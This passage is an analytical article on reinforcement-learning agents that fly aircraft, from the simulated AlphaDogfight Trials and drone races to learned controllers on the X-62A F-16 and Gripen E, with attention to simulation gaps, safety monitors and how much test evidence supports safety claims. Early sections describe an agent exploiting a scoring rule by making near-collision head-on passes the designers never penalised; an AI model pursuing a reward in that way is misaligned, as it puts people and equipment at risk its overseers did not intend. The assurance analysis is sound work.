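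The damage formula makes the agent's choice easy to understand. Suppose two aircraft approach head-on at 500 miles per hour each, closing the gap by about 1,470 feet every second. They cross the scoring zone, from 3,000 down to 500 feet, in 1.7 seconds. An agent that keeps its aim throughout does 64 per cent of its damage in the last 1,000 feet, all of which it would give up by breaking off at 1,500 feet to be safe. Holding on to 500 feet leaves it about a third of a second to avoid a collision. The rules that Pope and colleagues set out reward the damage and include no penalty for passing too close.

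Lockheed's rewards had the same effect, and in this case the engineers could trace it to a particular term. The control-zone policy earned points for being behind the opponent. The shooters' reward left out the opponent's direction and kept only the aim, the gun and the minimum height, so they learned to attack "from all sides, including head on". The aggressive shooter also earned more for holding its aim at close range, about 3.7 points per step at 1,200 feet compared with about 2.2 at 2,700 feet.

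Bell told Sandboxx News, in *AI WINS FLAWLESS VICTORY AGAINST HUMAN FIGHTER PILOT IN DARPA DOGFIGHT*, that the agent gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and limiting its own risk, and would take a head-on pass if it saw a 51 per cent chance of a kill. Suppose that a kill scores 1 point, a loss scores −1, and every pass without a kill is a loss. The average score is then 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, which is above zero, so the policy attacks. A pilot would hardly accept a 49 per cent chance of being shot down. If a loss scored −10, the same pass would average −4.39, and attacking would be worthwhile only if the chance of a kill were above about 91 per cent.

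Bell said that Heron could make the agent more cautious. He also argued, correctly, that a tactic can frighten human pilots and still be effective. Training rules do not bind anyone in a real war, and a commander might accept the risk for a cheap drone. But the agent flew as it did because of the scoring, which took none of this into account and left out things that fighter pilots learn to respect.

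The obvious remedy is to add the missing penalties, but the designers must think of them first. DeMay and colleagues warn that extra rewards based on expert knowledge are "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". An engineer on the Georgia Tech Research Institute's team said in GTRI (2020) that its agent had learned behaviour nobody taught it. He considered this a pleasant surprise, which it was in a contest, but someone who had to assure the agent would want to know what else it might have learned.

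### What the simulation left out

The simulator gave each agent its opponent's exact position, speed and attitude, with no sensor noise. A real fighter has to estimate these from radar and other sensors. The laboratory designed Banger's display to give him matching information, including the opponent's distance and relative height, but he still had to find the other aircraft by eye in a low-resolution headset, which is not how pilots normally train.

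Other simplifications helped the human. Banger turned at 9 g, nine times the force of gravity, without feeling it. The Navy commander recalled going home and taking a nap after holding 9 g for about 30 seconds in a centrifuge.

The simulated gun favoured any pilot with perfect aim. Pressman (2020), in *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won*, compared it to a laser beam. With a real gun, a pilot has to aim ahead of the target to allow for the shells' flight, and even then the Navy commander thought a head-on shot was unlikely to hit.

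The agents also fought in the same simulator in which they had trained, so the contest did not test the simulation-to-reality gap. The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* quotes Colonel Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, raising the possibility that an agent had been "latching onto some weird digital artifact", though he did not identify one.

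Lockheed's team found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by around 0.000001 between graphics processors. Over thousands of steps, these differences grew and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The engineers cut off the extra decimal places in training to keep the behaviour consistent. This matters for assurance because test results from one computer may not hold exactly on another, even when the policy is frozen.

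### What the organisers claimed

Javorsek said he wanted to earn pilots' respect by showing that an agent could learn basic fighter manoeuvres and use them in a simulated fight. He described the result as a win in a "limited environment", and told Air & Space Forces Magazine that he would call the event a success if it convinced just a couple of pilots. DeMay and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn close-range air combat and beat an expert, but acknowledge that the perfect information was unrealistic. They add that AI is meant to work alongside pilots, not to replace them.

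Most of the criticisms above do not contradict these modest claims, but some of DARPA's other statements went further. As the final opened, its acting deputy director said the tools were ready for weapons designers to use, and Javorsek wrote in his 2021 slides that it is "not debatable" that pilots without AI will lose to opponents who have it. The contest cannot support either statement, because it took place entirely in simulation. Javorsek estimated that even a perfect system would need about ten years to reach a combat fighter. Test flights came sooner, and Johns Hopkins APL later helped to prepare one in which the Secretary of the Air Force rode in an AI-piloted F-16.

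## Learned controllers on small drones

The AlphaDogfight Trials were simulated, so they could not show how a learned controller performs in real flight. Small drones are the cheapest way to test this, since nobody is on board and a crash costs only the airframe. Experiments with them have also produced the best measurements so far of training time and of how much performance a controller loses outside the simulator.

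### Racing against human champions

In drone racing, pilots steer four-rotor drones through a series of gates at speeds above 100 km/h, wearing headsets that show video from the drone's camera. In a 2019 competition for autonomous drones, the two best teams took almost twice as long as a professional pilot to complete the track. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, the first autonomous drone to race at the level of human champions.

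Swift's perception software combines camera images with measurements of acceleration and rotation to recognise the gates and estimate the drone's position. A small neural network, the policy, turns this estimate into a total thrust and three rates of rotation. These are the same commands that human racing pilots give, and the policy does not set the speed of each motor. In training, the policy received a higher reward for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, which makes the position estimate more accurate.

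Swift raced three champion pilots on a 75-metre lap with seven gates. The drones had the same weight, shape and propulsion, and the pilots had a week to practise on the track.

| Opponent | Races | Swift's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 9 | 5 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 7 | 4 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 9 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 15 |

Swift also set the fastest race time, half a second ahead of the best human time. But it won 60 per cent of only 25 races, which is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 41 to 77 per cent. The results therefore show that Swift was competitive with the champions, but not that it was better.

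Of the ten races Swift lost, it lost four by colliding with the opponent, four by hitting a gate and two because it was slower. Its policy received no information about the other drone and always flew for the fastest expected time, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind. A human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to reduce the risk of a crash. Human pilots can also hit something at full speed and carry on if the drone still works, but Swift was not trained to recover from a crash.

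Swift had some advantages unrelated to tactics. It responded to sensor input in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it could measure accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel. But its camera took 30 images a second while the pilots' cameras took 120, and changes in lighting could make its perception fail. Kaufmann and colleagues wrote that fixing such weaknesses could allow competitions in which teams have limited access to the track and the drone.

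In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology won a competition in Abu Dhabi in which AI teams and human pilots flew the same model of drone, which the organisers had designed. *Autonomous Drone from TU Delft Defeats Human Champions in Historic Racing First*, published by MAVLab, the university laboratory that built the winning AI, reports that the drone had a single forward-looking camera and beat three former world champions of the Drone Champions League. The drone reached 95.8 km/h and finished ahead of 13 other AI teams before winning a knockout against the human finalists, according to Delta's *AI Drone from TU Delft outpaces human pilots at World Championship in Abu Dhabi*. Delta calls this the first time an autonomous drone has beaten people in an official race, which excludes Swift's races because its developers arranged them.

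A knockout consists of few races, so the victory is weak evidence of how often the Delft drone crashes. It gives some indication of development time, because the European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) traces the winning AI to work in one of its laboratories a few years earlier.

### A learned flight control law on a fixed-wing drone

Unlike racing drones, which can hover, fixed-wing drones have to keep moving and can stall, so they are a closer guide to jets. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021) trained a controller for the Skywalker X8, a flying wing that weighed 3.8 kilograms as flown, and tested it in Norway in September 2021. The controller did the work of a flight control law. A pilot or a conventional guidance system specified the roll and pitch angles, and 50 times a second the controller set the two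 elevons, surfaces that combine the functions of elevator and aileron.

The reward was cruder than the smooth curve the Turkish engineers later used. At each step, the agent earned 0.5 for keeping its roll error within 3 degrees, another 0.5 for the same accuracy in pitch, and 0.167 for each of the two rates of rotation that stayed below 4.3 degrees per second. It earned nothing outside these limits. The team found that the agent learned faster and performed better by the end of training with this all-or-nothing scoring than with a graded reward.

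Bøhn and colleagues report that their method needs as little as "three minutes of flight data". This data was simulated, and consisted of 10,000 steps at 50 steps a second, or 200 seconds of flight. The resulting controller was stable on the real aircraft but could not follow the most aggressive manoeuvres. Full performance took about 40,000 steps, or 13 minutes of simulated flight, which an ordinary desktop processor completed in 16 minutes. The step count excludes 100 seconds of random simulated flying that the team used to start the training. Even with that included, the method needed fewer steps than most comparable projects, which took hundreds of thousands or millions.

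The sixteen minutes also exclude the work of building the simulator. The aerodynamic model came from wind-tunnel tests and airflow calculations, and the team revised the simulation repeatedly after trips to the airfield. Its predictions still differed noticeably from in-flight measurements, particularly for the pitching moment, which turns the nose up or down.

The team compared the agent with ArduPlane, a widely used open-source autopilot built from PID controllers. Both responded about equally fast to sudden changes in the commanded angles, but the agent settled slightly away from them. By the team's measure, the agent's commands were 2 per cent less smooth than ArduPlane's in roll and 44 per cent less smooth in pitch.

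The wind averaged 12.5 metres per second during the comparison, or 70 per cent of the aircraft's cruising speed. After the ArduPlane flights, the aircraft suffered structural damage while not under the agent's control. The team repaired it with a new wing and duct tape before the agent flew it. The repair makes the comparison less exact, but it also shows that the agent could fly an aircraft that differed from the one in its simulator. The flights did not test the violent manoeuvres in which linear methods fail.

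Bøhn and colleagues also tried to find out what the network had learned by changing one input at a time and recording its output. Near level flight, the network behaved much like a conventional controller, although it reacted to pitch errors about three times as strongly as ArduPlane did. Control surfaces have more effect at high speed, so ArduPlane reduces its commands as the aircraft accelerates. The network had not learned to do this. An engineer would want to know about such an omission before approving the controller, but this method can miss effects that arise when several inputs change at once.

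### Flights towards virtual targets

*Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (Van Hamersveld, Smeur and Kriachko, 2026) describes a single network that set the throttle and all the control surfaces of a 2.9-kilogram aircraft to steer it towards an airborne target. The team trained more than 120 policies, and retraining one from scratch usually took several hours of computing.

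When early flights failed, the team could not tell whether the controller or the camera system was at fault, so they replaced the real target with a virtual one. Software used the aircraft's position and attitude to calculate where an object 1.7 metres wide would appear in the camera image, and passed the result to the controller. Any remaining failure was then more likely to come from the control side.

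Two faults were unrelated to aerodynamics. The onboard software supplied the policy with 10 to 20 readings a second, but the policy had trained on 40 to 50. The policy also used the time since the start of the attempt as an input. In flight, the controller ran continuously while the pilot switched its control of the aircraft on and off, so this number grew far beyond any value in training and the aircraft behaved unpredictably. The team removed the input.

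By the team's count, the aircraft reached a stationary virtual target in five of six attempts. In two of those five, the pilot had switched to a conventional stabilised mode just before the aircraft got there, so the agent completed only three passes itself. In the remaining attempt, the aircraft turned away about 70 metres short. When the target moved at 8 metres per second, the aircraft passed within 3 metres of it in four of eight attempts, once as close as 0.3 metres. It missed by a few metres in two others, and the team stopped the last two when the aircraft steered away. They think the software that estimates the target's position had produced values unlike any in training.

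Van Hamersveld and colleagues conclude that the controller transferred from simulator to aircraft, which is fair in the sense that the aircraft flew much as it had in simulation. They compared it with two conventional controllers only in the simulator, so the flights cannot show which approach works better in real flight.

After the flights, the team found that the training simulator's code had mixed up two frames of reference, which made turning about twice as hard as it should have been. The policy had still flown the real aircraft successfully, which the team takes as evidence of robustness. The result is less comforting for assurance, because a series of successful flight tests had not revealed a serious error in the simulator.

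The agent also swung the rudder back and forth almost constantly, in simulation and in flight, making the aircraft yaw visibly. The team never found the cause. They considered whether the motion helped the agent judge distance, find a lost target or slow the aircraft, but found evidence against each idea. When they gave the rudder to a conventional controller in simulation, the success rate hardly changed.

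### How much performance the controllers lost

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, measured the loss more directly. They ran the same test in simulation and on a Crazyflie 2.1+, a four-rotor drone that weighs 27 grams. Each controller had to climb to 0.5 metres, then to 1 metre, and return to 0.5. Four of the controllers used reinforcement learning. The fifth was a conventional linear controller with gains calculated from a model. All five were designed to optimise the same objective function.

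One of the scores was the time-weighted error, which multiplies the size of the height error *e* by the time *t* since the start and adds up the result:

ITAE = ∫ t |e(t)| dt

An error that persists late in the test therefore counts for more than a brief one at the beginning.

| Controller | Simulation | Real drone | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional linear | 37.1 | 53.4 | +44% |
| DDPG (learned) | 39.3 | 63.1 | +61% |
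| TD3 (learned) | 33.9 | 50.1 | +48% |
| TD-MPC2 (learned) | 47.6 | 58.7 | +23% |
| PPO (learned) | 60.3 | 55.2 | −8% |

Agyei and colleagues summarise this as a rise of 35 to 60 per cent for all the algorithms, but in their own results only two of the five controllers fall within that range, or three if DDPG's 61 per cent counts. PPO, which had the worst score in simulation, did slightly better on the real drone.

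The conventional controller lost about as much performance between simulation and the drone as the learned ones, so the loss is not specific to reinforcement learning. The simulator represented the drone only by its height and vertical speed, which was too simple for any of the controllers. The learned controllers' response did slow down more, however. Rise time, the time a controller takes to cover most of a step in height, went from 0.23 seconds in simulation to 0.30 on the drone for the conventional controller, and from 0.20 to 0.30 seconds in simulation to 0.60 to 0.80 on the drone for the learned ones.

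The team concludes that the learned controllers did not perform significantly better than simple feedback. Holding height is also one of the easiest tasks in flight control, and the percentages are a poor guide to what an aerobatic jet would lose.

### Delay, wrong aerodynamics and noise

On a real aircraft, all the sources of error act together. In *FALCON-S*, El Hariry, Lima and colleagues (2026) separated them in a simulator. They tested policies that could follow commanded bank angles in ideal conditions, adding one disturbance at a time to two simulated aircraft: the Airship V7, a prototype designed to fly close to the ground, and the Volantex Ranger, a small radio-controlled aeroplane. The table gives the typical error in bank angle at the most severe setting.

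| Disturbance | Airship V7 | Volantex Ranger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0° | 1.3° |
| Sensor noise | 2.0° | 1.4° |
| Readings 80 ms late | 20.6° | 9.7° |
| Commands 100 ms late | 21.7° | 11.7° |

Delay did great harm because each correction arrived after the error had already changed. The aircraft overshoots, the opposite correction also arrives late, and the aircraft oscillates. Turbulence was the only disturbance that ended runs. In the strongest turbulence, the Ranger left its flight envelope in all four test manoeuvres, although delay had affected it less than it affected the V7.

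Oscillation was also the first problem that Bøhn and colleagues met in the field. Their aircraft pitched up and down so badly that they had to halve the agent's commands to keep it in the air. They suspected that the simulator exaggerated damping, the airflow's resistance to rotation, so they cut the figure for pitch to a tenth, but this helped only a little. They then trained a new agent with a delay of 100 milliseconds between command and response, and the oscillation almost disappeared, although they estimated the real delay at only about 10 milliseconds. The extra delay probably worked by forcing the agent to make gentler corrections, which would leave a larger phase margin for many kinds of error.

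Errors in the simulated aerodynamics can have subtler effects. The X8 rolled more slowly to the left than to the right because the simulator had overestimated the twisting force from the propeller, and the agent had learned to oppose it too strongly. An agent trained without that force rolled more evenly. The small constant errors in roll and pitch were harder to remove. They did not appear in the same form in the simulator, and several changes to the training failed to eliminate them. The team eventually measured the error in flight and compensated for it outside the network by adjusting the commanded angles.

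The sensor noise in the FALCON-S test did almost no harm, probably because random errors average out over many readings. Persistent errors are more dangerous. The aircraft that turned away from its virtual targets was probably responding to an estimate that stayed wrong for several seconds.

### Remedies and what they leave uncovered

Bøhn and colleagues used domain randomisation. They estimated the uncertainty in each parameter of their aircraft model, then drew new values at the start of every episode, along with a steady wind of up to 15 metres per second. The agent received its last ten sets of measurements, from which it could infer how the current version of the aircraft was responding. An agent given only the latest measurements never learned to keep the aircraft stable.

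Engineers who use randomisation have to choose how much to vary the simulated aircraft's properties. Van Hamersveld and colleagues varied them by up to 30 per cent, a figure they took from earlier work. They say that this much variation reduces performance, because the policy has to suit many aircraft at once, and that they do not know whether it was necessary. Randomisation also cannot prepare a policy for effects that the simulator leaves out.

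Swift's developers measured the simulator's errors and corrected them. They flew the drone around the track with an early policy while a motion-capture system recorded its exact position, then compared the recordings with the simulator to get two sets of differences, called residuals. Errors in the drone's estimate of its own position were partly random, so they fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a range of likely errors. Errors in the simulated forces were mostly repeatable, so they used a simpler method that looks up the most similar recorded cases. They added both models to the simulator and trained the policy further.

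Residual models can capture effects that nobody thought to write into the simulator, but only for conditions in which the drone has already flown. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the simulator's errors depend on the track, the drone, the sensors and the surroundings. Collecting the data for a manoeuvre at the edge of a jet's flight envelope would mean flying the dangerous manoeuvre first.

To discourage jerky commands, the Stanford and Turkish teams subtracted a penalty from the reward. Bøhn and colleagues instead added penalties directly to the function that the training algorithm optimises. Two of them are:

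J₁ = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

J₂ = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s′ₜ)‖

Here π(sₜ) is the command the policy gives in state sₜ, and s′ₜ is the same state with a little random noise added. The first penalty grows when the command jumps from one step to the next. The second grows when two nearly identical states lead to different commands, which would make the controller sensitive to sensor noise. Training can still produce a controller that moves abruptly if the gains elsewhere in the score outweigh the smoothness penalty. The 2026 aircraft's reward penalised both abrupt commands and rapid rotation, but its rudder still oscillated.

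Adversarial training searches for difficult conditions instead of drawing them at random. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty*, Marquis, Wilhelm and colleagues (2025) trained two policies against each other in simulation. One flew a 4.9-kilogram aircraft along a looping path, while the adversary altered the aerodynamic forces and moments on it, within limits the team took from flight data. The adversary lost whatever reward the first policy earned. The algorithm alternated between the two policies, improving one while holding the other fixed.

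The team compared adversarial training with random variation inside the same limits, and tested every policy against a new adversary in 1,000 simulated flights. After 500 rounds of training, the largest deviation from the path in a flight averaged 6.5 metres for the adversarially trained policies and 8.8 metres for the others. The gap was wider in the worst cases, where the adversarially trained policies rarely strayed beyond 15 metres and the others sometimes reached 25. After only 100 rounds, however, adversarial training gave the worst results of all, averaging 10.9 metres, probably because the policy had to learn to fly while the adversary was disrupting it.

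This robustness takes 500 rounds of training, or about 8.2 million steps and 91 hours of simulated flight, for the flying policy alone, compared with 13 minutes for the X8's agent, though the two tasks differ. The policy is also protected only against changes to the forces that the adversary could alter, within the limits set for it. A fatal combination may exist even if the adversary fails to find one, because the adversary also learns by trial and error. Marquis and colleagues left flight tests to future work.

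### Why a drone's crash rate is not good enough for a crew

Swift lost at least 8 of its 25 races, or 32 per cent, because of collisions. This is tolerable in drone racing because human pilots crash too and a wrecked drone can be replaced. Failed flights also help developers find faults. The Norwegian team learned about its oscillation from an aircraft that could barely stay in the air, and the 2026 team found its data-rate fault in the same way. With people aboard, engineers would have to find such faults before they appeared in flight.

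A short run of successful flights does not show that a controller is safe either. If its crash rate per flight is *p* and the flights are independent, the chance of *n* flights without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. After 25 flights without a crash, the crash rate could still be as high as 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a crash, all with the same frozen policy and in conditions like those of its intended use. Retraining the policy would in principle restart the count. Passenger aircraft must meet far stricter limits on catastrophic failure than one in a thousand flights.

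In both fixed-wing projects, a pilot on the ground could take control from the agent at any time, and in Norway the pilot also handled every take-off and landing with the conventional system. The flights therefore tested how well an agent flies under supervision. Full-size test aircraft carry a safety pilot for the same protection, but a wrong command could kill that pilot as well as other people.

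## Learned agents on full-size fighters: the F-16 and the Gripen E

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme saved a year or more by skipping the planned flights of its agents on small aircraft, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). In December 2022 the agents went straight from the simulator to the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. The X-62A, also called VISTA, can imitate the handling of other aircraft, and a recent upgrade had allowed software to fly it. A safety pilot on board could take over from the agent. An automatic system of "safety trips" monitored more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current.

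### First flights against simulated opponents

The team flew 12 tests between 1 and 16 December, according to Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet*. ACE shared the tests with an Air Force Research Laboratory programme, whose agents flew engagements at longer range. All the opponents were simulated, which was a sensible first step because the aircraft could not collide with them.

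EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), which had run the AlphaDogfight Trials, each supplied agents for ACE. APL also built the software framework that connects agents of different designs to the aircraft. Engineers could swap one agent for another in minutes, and the two programmes sometimes finished tests within hours of each other.

Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE for DARPA, said the team had no major problems but did "encounter some differences compared to simulation-based results". He did not say what the differences were or how large. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* also describes the difference between simulation and live flight as one of the most significant lessons of the tests. The agents could evidently fly the aircraft despite these differences, but neither account gives a measure of how much performance they lost.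 The drone researchers did publish such measurements.

The X-62A may itself have narrowed the gap between simulation and flight. In these tests its software made it handle like an ordinary F-16, the type the agents had trained on. Engineers could in principle adjust that software to bring the aircraft's response closer to the simulator's, which would be harder on a standard fighter.

### Which layer the F-16 agents command

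The F-16 depends on its flight control law to stay in the air. Its relaxed static stability makes it more manoeuvrable but means the bare airframe does not return to steady flight after a disturbance. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that a pilot's stick movement is therefore only a "request", which the flight control system turns into movements of the control surfaces. Search also reports that the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle. They replaced the pilot and left the flight control law unchanged, as in the AlphaDogfight Trials.

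Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) describe the X-62A's interface in more detail in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. Their software sent the aircraft two commands, a roll rate and a load factor (the ratio of lift to weight, which a pilot feels as g). Lockheed Martin's interface converted the load factor into a pitch rate. Lower layers then calculated how far to move the elevator, ailerons and rudder. A human pilot was flying in these September 2024 tests, but the interface is the one built for autonomous control.

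*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) used a learned agent that gave almost the same commands, though only in simulation. The agent was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to hold height, heading and speed on a model of the X-62A derived from flight tests. It set the engine's power lever and commanded the roll rate and load factor. Stick movements and load-factor commands are different inputs, but a conventional control law carries out both.

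The simplified equation that Singletary and colleagues use for the pitch angle θ shows how much work this saves the agent:

dθ/dt = (g/V)(N cos φ − cos θ)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *V* is speed, *N* is load factor and φ is bank angle. In straight and level flight, a load factor of 1 holds the nose steady. Raising it to 4 at 200 metres per second makes the nose rise at (9.81/200) × 3 = 0.147 radians, or about 8.4 degrees, per second. The elevator movement needed to produce 4 g changes with speed and height, but the control law calculates it, so the agent does not have to learn it.

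The aircraft also takes time to respond. Singletary and colleagues model this as:

dN/dt = (u − N)/τ

In this model, the load factor *N* moves towards the commanded value *u* at a rate set by the time constant τ and never overshoots. On the real aircraft, when the pilot pulled hard and the software capped the command at 4 g, the measured load factor briefly exceeded the cap by a fraction of a g. The conventional layers reduce the gap between simulation and reality, but this overshoot shows that they do not remove it.

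Because the control law stabilises the airframe, the flights do not show that an agent could do so. According to Search, an agent that controlled the surfaces directly would be unlikely to succeed. The learned controller on the Norwegian drone did control them directly, but that aircraft was far smaller.

### Dogfights with a crewed F-16

In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes the flights as the first within-visual-range tests in the air between an AI-flown F-16 and a human-flown one. The team began with defensive manoeuvres and went on to nose-to-nose passes. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

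If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two aircraft, as seems likely, they would close a 2,000-foot gap in about 1.1 seconds on a collision course. In that time, a safety pilot would have to notice the mistake, decide to act and disconnect the agent, and the aircraft would still have to turn away. The safety pilot offers little protection at such moments, so safety depends much more on keeping the aircraft well apart.

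The agents did better on this point than Heron's had in the AlphaDogfight Trials. Their closest reported approach was four times the 500-foot minimum in the US training rules. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reports that the team encoded safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and that a DARPA video said the aircraft never violated human norms for safe flight. The article does not explain whether the policies had learned to keep their distance or whether separate software enforced it. The distinction matters for assurance because engineers can inspect a fixed rule much more easily than a learned policy.

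Kohler reports that the safety pilots never needed to disconnect the agent in the dogfights, but he gives no figure for the programme's other test flights. He also does not say whether the automatic safety trips ever disconnected an agent, or how many dogfights took place. The number of dogfights matters because zero interventions in five would be much weaker evidence than zero in a hundred.

Officials refused to release the agents' record of wins and losses, citing national security. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Test Pilot School, said only that the agents "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won missed much of what the team had tested. His point holds for safety, because an agent can win by flying dangerously, as Heron's did in 2020. But the public accounts also leave out results that would help assess safety, such as how far the aircraft departed from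 the flight path the simulator had predicted.

### What changed between flights

The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. Engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight so that the aircraft could fly again the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

The line count is hard to interpret because Kohler does not separate changes to the agents from changes to the software around them. Retraining can also completely change a policy's behaviour by altering the network's weights, without changing any code.

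Frequent changes helped the team correct faults quickly. After each flight, Shield AI's engineers discussed with the test pilots whether the agent had made good decisions and whether the pilots could anticipate them. The engineers then revised the agent before the next sortie instead of waiting for a formal test event. This is a good way to develop an agent, but the 21 flights therefore tested successive versions of it rather than one fixed policy.

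An Air Force Research Laboratory official said the design of the safety trips allowed the team to fly, update and refly its agents within hours. The Air Force could accept new agents at this pace because it had protections that did not depend on the agents. That made the X-62A an excellent aircraft for experiments, but its safety record reflects the agent, monitor and crew together.

### Live sensor data in 2026

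The ACE agents also had better information than a pilot normally has. Search explains that they received the opponent's state directly, in fewer than 100 parameters, whereas real sensors can produce megabits of data every second. Infrared sensors can lose a target with too little contrast against the sky, and some radars give ambiguous readings of range and speed. An agent trained on perfect data may respond badly to such errors, as the small interceptor drone probably did when it turned away from its virtual target.

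In April 2026 the Test Pilot School tested an agent on live sensor data. The X-62A carried an infrared pod that tracked a real T-38 jet trainer, and the agent used the pod's measurements to steer the X-62A towards the T-38. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agent completed 27 intercepts over eight flights. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin, whose Skunk Works division supplied the agent, announced the result on 4 August, according to *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026).

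These flights tested the chain from sensor to manoeuvre, which the earlier flights had largely bypassed. The agent completed 27 intercepts, but neither account gives the number attempted, so the success rate is unknown. Even 27 successes in 27 attempts would be consistent with a failure rate as high as 10 per cent, by the same calculation as for crash-free drone flights. The Air Force's own account, Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, also does not describe how Lockheed trained the agent. The intercepts are therefore good evidence that software can fly a fighter from live sensor data, but weaker evidence about reinforcement learning.

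A second set of tests that month used another company's agent on the aircraft and tried out rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits their operators chose. Engineers finished the ground tests for both programmes within three months.

### Standard F-16s with an autonomy kit

The X-62A is a single, heavily modified aircraft, and Search argues that it is too slow and costly a testbed for developing large numbers of autonomous aircraft. The Air Force and DARPA have therefore converted a group of ordinary F-16s under the Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme. In July 2026 DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was controlling one of them in flight tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida.

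The conversion kit connects the agent to the flight controls and mission systems without changing the jet's core software, so the F-16's own control law probably still carries out the agent's commands, as on the X-62A. The pilot stays in the cockpit to monitor the agent and can switch between human and AI control. DARPA does not specify which commands the agent gives or mention an automatic monitor like the safety trips.

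VENOM aircraft will test agents for Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), the DARPA programme that follows ACE. AIR is meant to move from single aircraft to several flying together, at longer ranges and with less complete information. Testing on several similar aircraft should eventually produce better evidence than the X-62A can, because testers can repeat a test more often and check whether an agent depends on the peculiarities of one airframe. The July announcement gives no number of flights or test results, so for now it shows only that an agent has flown a converted standard F-16.

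### Centaur and Saab's agents on the Gripen E

The Swedish manufacturer Saab has tested agents on the Gripen E, the newest version of its Gripen fighter. The first it announced was Centaur, from the European defence company Helsing. According to Saab (2025), Centaur made three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025 and manoeuvred the aircraft in engagements beyond visual range. It also signalled to the pilot when to fire, which left the decision to use a weapon with the pilot. Nordic Defence Sector reports that a safety pilot on board was ready to take control.

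On the third flight, Centaur faced a real Gripen D and used sensor data to track it. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles between the aircraft, and sometimes cut off data from command and control to see whether the agent could manage without it. This made the test more informative than a single rehearsed engagement, but Saab reports no results for the separate conditions. According to GovConExec, Helsing says it trained Centaur by reinforcement learning for more than 500,000 flight hours. Nearly all of that must have been simulated, since 500,000 hours is about 57 years of continuous flying.

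In autumn 2026, Saab disclosed that it had also developed its own agents and had been flying them on the Gripen E for around two years (AIN, *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development*, 2026). Their first flights would therefore have come some months before Centaur's. According to Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials*, one agent controlled the aircraft in engagements beyond visual range after Saab's agents had accumulated millions of simulated flight hours. Saab uses other techniques as well as reinforcement learning, and the reports do not specify which method produced each agent that flew.

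Peter Nilsson, Saab's head of advanced programmes, told journalists that the agents were ready for operational deployment. He said the remaining obstacle was whether Sweden's air force and defence procurement agency could absorb them, which could take "months, or single digits of years". This is a manufacturer's judgement of its own product, and the reports include no failure rate or independent assessment to support it. As Saab emphasises, the Gripen E is an operational fighter and the X-62A is experimental, but AIN identifies the Gripen in its photograph of the trials as an early development model.

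### What separating the software protects

Saab could try new agents quickly because the Gripen E keeps its mission software separate from its flight-critical software, which includes the flight control law. Mission software handles tasks such as combining sensor data and advising the pilot. An agent in the mission software gives commands, and the conventional control law moves the control surfaces to carry them out.

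This arrangement protects against some failures. If the agent commands a turn that would overstress the wings, the control law can limit the turn. If the agent's program stops, the control law should still keep the aircraft stable while the pilot takes over. Engineers can also replace the agent without rewriting the control law, so they do not have to repeat all the work that showed the law to be sound.

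A control law cannot check whether the agent has chosen a sensible flight path. Suppose an agent at a height of 1,000 metres commands a steady descent at 20 degrees and 200 metres per second. The aircraft descends about 68 metres every second and hits the ground in less than 15 seconds. It may stay within its limits for speed, attitude and load until impact, and a control law that followed the command perfectly would have worked as designed.

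Keeping an agent out of the flight-critical software also does not make its decisions any less critical to safety once mission software can steer the aircraft. A pilot may notice bad advice from the software and ignore it, but when an agent has control, the aircraft acts on its mistakes at once. A safety pilot can still intervene on a crewed Gripen, but Saab also intends its agents for uncrewed aircraft, which have nobody on board to intervene.

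### Evidence of transfer without a failure rate

The AlphaDogfight Trials left open whether agents trained largely in simulation could control full-size fighters in demanding manoeuvres. The X-62A and Gripen E flights showed that they can, on two types of aircraft and against real opponents.

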